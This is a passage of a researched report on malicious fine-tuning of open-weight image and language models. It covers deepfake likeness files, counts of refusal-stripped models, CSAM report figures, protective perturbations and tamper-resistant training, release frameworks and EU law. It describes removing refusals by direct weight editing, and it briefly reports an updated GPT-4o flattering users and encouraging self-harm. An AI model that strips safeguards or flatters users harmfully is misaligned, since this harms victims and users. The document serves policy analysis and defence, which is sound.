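$$x_t = \sqrt{1-t}\;x + \sqrt{t}\;n, \qquad L = \lVert n - \hat n_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

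where $t$ sets the amount of noise, from 0 to 1, and $\hat n_\theta$ is the network's guess. When $t$ is high, the picture is barely visible, so the network can guess well only if it knows what a picture with that caption probably looks like. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and a caption and remove the noise bit by bit until a new picture remains.

A user can make the network generate one person's face by continuing this training on photographs of that person, with a name or an invented word in the captions. With LoRA, the training adjusts the added matrices so that they connect the word to the face. The network can already generate faces from the side, in poor light or with different expressions, so the photographs only have to supply what is particular to this person. This training adds information that the model didn't have, unlike Microsoft's attack on the safeguards of an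 image generator.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites model descriptions in which makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertised as giving results in 15 minutes. The researchers did not train any models to check these figures, and some of the most popular models were trained on around 200 photographs. The finished LoRA file works offline with a public model. Users can combine it with other LoRA files, so its description does not reliably indicate what pictures people will make with it.

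### How many such files are there?

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large sharing site for image models, at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRA files. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers identified by hand 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site, and 96% of these depicted women.

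These figures are weaker evidence of what the models were for. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words.

In a later study, *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sharing sites, up to May 2026, for image models advertised for uses that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. Nearly all were LoRA files, and only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. This lower count is weak evidence of a decline, because the search used keywords taken from the sites' rules, and a model named after an actress may contain none of them. The rules had also changed, as Civitai extended a stricter policy on deepfakes to its whole site in May 2025, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content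 and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand on Civitai, where users could offer money for a model or picture they wanted. Between October 2023 and January 2025, users posted 4,847 of these requests, mostly for LoRA files. Of these, 323 were for a real person's likeness, and 289 of those were for a woman's. The average payment across all requests was about five or six dollars. Users included or asked for openly sexual material in only 24 of the requests for real people. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

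Removing a model from one site may not make it unavailable. Wang and colleagues examined 8,318 models listed by an archive site that publishes no content policy, and found that Civitai had removed 997 of them. All 997 were still available through the archive.

The researchers also tested 170 of the models they found. On requests that matched a model's advertised purpose, its pictures averaged 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, as scored by a judge model. Pictures from the general models that the tested models were built on averaged 3.07. The gap is small because the general models already produced harmful pictures. But the score doesn't measure resemblance to a particular person, which is what a likeness file adds.

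### From available files to documented harm

A download doesn't show that anyone made a harmful picture, and one download can be used to make thousands. Surveys of possible victims come closer to measuring the harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13% of UK teenagers had experienced such an image.

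The most direct evidence comes from organizations that receive reports of child sexual abuse material. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) gives figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material and works to remove it, published figures in *Harm without limits* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

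| What the organization counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearinghouse: reports of AI-generated material | 4,700 | 67,000 | |
| Internet Watch Foundation: reports with realistic AI-generated material | | 193 | 491 |
| Internet Watch Foundation: AI-generated videos | | 13 | 3,443 |

Some of the growth may come from better detection and more reporting, though the jump in videos probably comes more from better video generators. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. In 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse, and girls appeared in 97% of the illegal images. Its analysts can sometimes tell a picture is artificial only because they recognize the child and know the event never happened.

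The charity also found direct evidence of malicious fine-tuning. One dark-web forum it examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

It is unclear how much of the material comes from such models. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making it, but Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that people can also produce illegal images with an unmodified model. The figures in the table don't distinguish between modified and unmodified models.

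### Language models without refusals

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) published the largest count of altered language models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, they identified 11,598 without the usual refusals. These had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular each had at least 2.5 million, so the average is a poor guide to a typical model. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for all audiences.

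10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, which had made 936, has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs argues that removing a model has little effect because copies survive elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of that account's models survived. Because so few accounts make most of the copies, acting against them might achieve more than acting against the thousand or so people who make the originals.

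Fine-tuning is no longer the main way to make these models. People uploaded about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command. After that, they uploaded about 338 a month. The tool edits the model directly, using the single direction for refusal that Arditi and colleagues described. By early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals, which a defence against malicious fine-tuning would not have prevented, however effective.

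These models often comply with unsafe requests, as their makers promise. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models of this kind complied with 74.1% of such requests. There is less evidence about how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model. It used a language model to classify the programs, and 411 were labeled malicious by design, for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. No person checked the classifications. The programs had about seven "stars" each, GitHub's mark of approval, so most of them probably have few users.

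The other 1,232 programs could serve good or bad purposes. A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer, and a security tester may want one that will discuss an attack. None of these counts measures harm to victims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminals' use of AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

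### Protecting photographs and image generators

A person who publishes a photograph can try to make it useless for training. The protection software changes the pixels by amounts too faint to notice, chosen so that a model trained on the altered photograph learns the wrong thing. If $\delta$ is the alteration and $b$ limits its size, the software looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le b}\ L\big(\theta^*(x+\delta);\,x\big), \qquad \theta^*(x+\delta) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,x+\delta)$$

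This is the nested problem of *MetaPoison* with the roles reversed. The person in the photograph is the poisoner, and the stranger who trains on it is the victim. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) applies the idea to faces. Glaze (2023) protects artists' styles with a related method that makes a picture look to the network like work in another style.

These tools have done badly in independent tests. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to get round Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a third tool, Mist. The researchers confirmed this by having people compare imitations made by models trained on protected and unprotected art. They studied artistic style, so the result is only indirect evidence about faces.

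Even a stronger tool would face two practical problems. The person has to protect nearly every photograph, including those that friends post, because 20 unprotected ones may be enough. And the alteration is fixed once a photograph is published, so anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a better way to remove the alteration.

The other approach is to immunize the image generator itself before release, as SOPHON does with simulated fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite other versions by Zheng and Yeh (2024) and Abdalla and colleagues (2025). They also note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared the kinds of tamper-resistant training. As far as they know, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning by outside attackers.

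Immunization also can't protect models that are already public. Of the models Wang and colleagues found, 4,812 were built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022. A person who wants to imitate a face can keep using those weights, whatever protection newer models have.

### Which developers test for malicious fine-tuning?

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded family of open-weight language models that each of ten organizations released in 2025. Only OpenAI reported malicious fine-tuning tests, for gpt-oss. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release.

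The reports on image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, contained no such tests either. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may do something without reporting it. Their survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

The Chinese developer Z.AI took a different approach when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't mention whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5 was one of the ten model families in the survey, and Casper and colleagues found none of the safeguards they looked for in its report.

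### What the expert reports recommend

More than 30 countries and international organizations support the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio and colleagues assess the evidence but leave specific policy choices to governments. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, they say that the benefits of releasing open weights may outweigh the added risk, and that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases.

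The main recommendation in the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is that developers treat tests under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights. A company that keeps its weights can judge a model with its refusals and filters in place, but a developer who publishes them should judge it by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, together with Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in open release.

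This leads to three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed the refusals or fine-tuned the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should release in stages or restrict access, for instance to approved researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because filters and account bans can't compensate for what an open model can do. They ask for outside audits with full access to the weights, and for new tests whenever the training data, training methods or the model's tools change materially.

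The framework is voluntary, and the boundaries between its zones depend on an overall judgement of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Two developers could apply it to the same model in good faith and reach different decisions. The test result also depends on how strong the attack is. A developer who tries only one learning rate may report that a model is safe when a search over 40 settings, as in TamperBench, would have broken it.

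### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers who publish weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training has taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

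Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for them to search for dangerous abilities as hard as a realistic attacker would, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. That comes close to requiring malicious fine-tuning tests, though only for the largest models. Neither the Act nor the code forbids publishing a model's weights.

Someone who modifies a model can take on these duties too, but Tse and colleagues explain that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested checking, as a rough test, whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. An attack with ten samples uses a tiny fraction of that.

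Other rules address particular uses. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It should be easiest to enforce against companies that sell such apps openly. It is harder to apply to a LoRA file on a sharing site, because the file does nothing until someone combines it with a public model.

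Laws against the files themselves would close that gap, because prosecutors would not have to prove which pictures a model had produced. In March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that the UK Parliament was close to passing a bill that would criminalize making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse material. No US federal law did so explicitly. EU lawmakers were negotiating a directive that would criminalize creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing such models. The foundation calls for this ban in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*.

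### The dispute over open weights

The main argument against publishing the weights of powerful models is that nobody can take them back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done that with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month later that year. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it. The developer also can't see how people use the model, so it may not learn of the harm.

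Supporters reply that openness makes models safer in other ways. Much of what researchers know about malicious fine-tuning comes from models whose weights they could examine. Because TAR's developers had published the protected model, Qi, Wei and colleagues could show that it was weaker than reported. Tse and colleagues list further benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company. Small firms can build on open models to compete with large ones. Speakers of languages that big developers neglect can adapt the models, as can security teams defending their own systems. The attacks through OpenAI's service also showed that closed models can be maliciously fine-tuned.

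Much of the disagreement is about what a new release should be compared with. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as capable, one more release adds little risk, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied partly on that argument. But every developer can make the same argument in turn. If each release is only 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, 15 releases in a row double the danger, although none looked important by itself. For image generators, the comparison partly favours release, because capable models have been public since 2022 and withholding a new one would not remove them. But a new model can still make abuse easier or more convincing. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of models for generating images of celebrities rose sharply in August 2024, the month FLUX came out.

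Some researchers propose options between fully open and fully closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer has shown a model to be. Casper and colleagues suggest staged releases, so that developers can find problems while they still control the weights. Restricted access can preserve much of the research value of open release, because approved outsiders can still study the model. It does less for privacy and competition, which require that people can run the model without the developer's permission.
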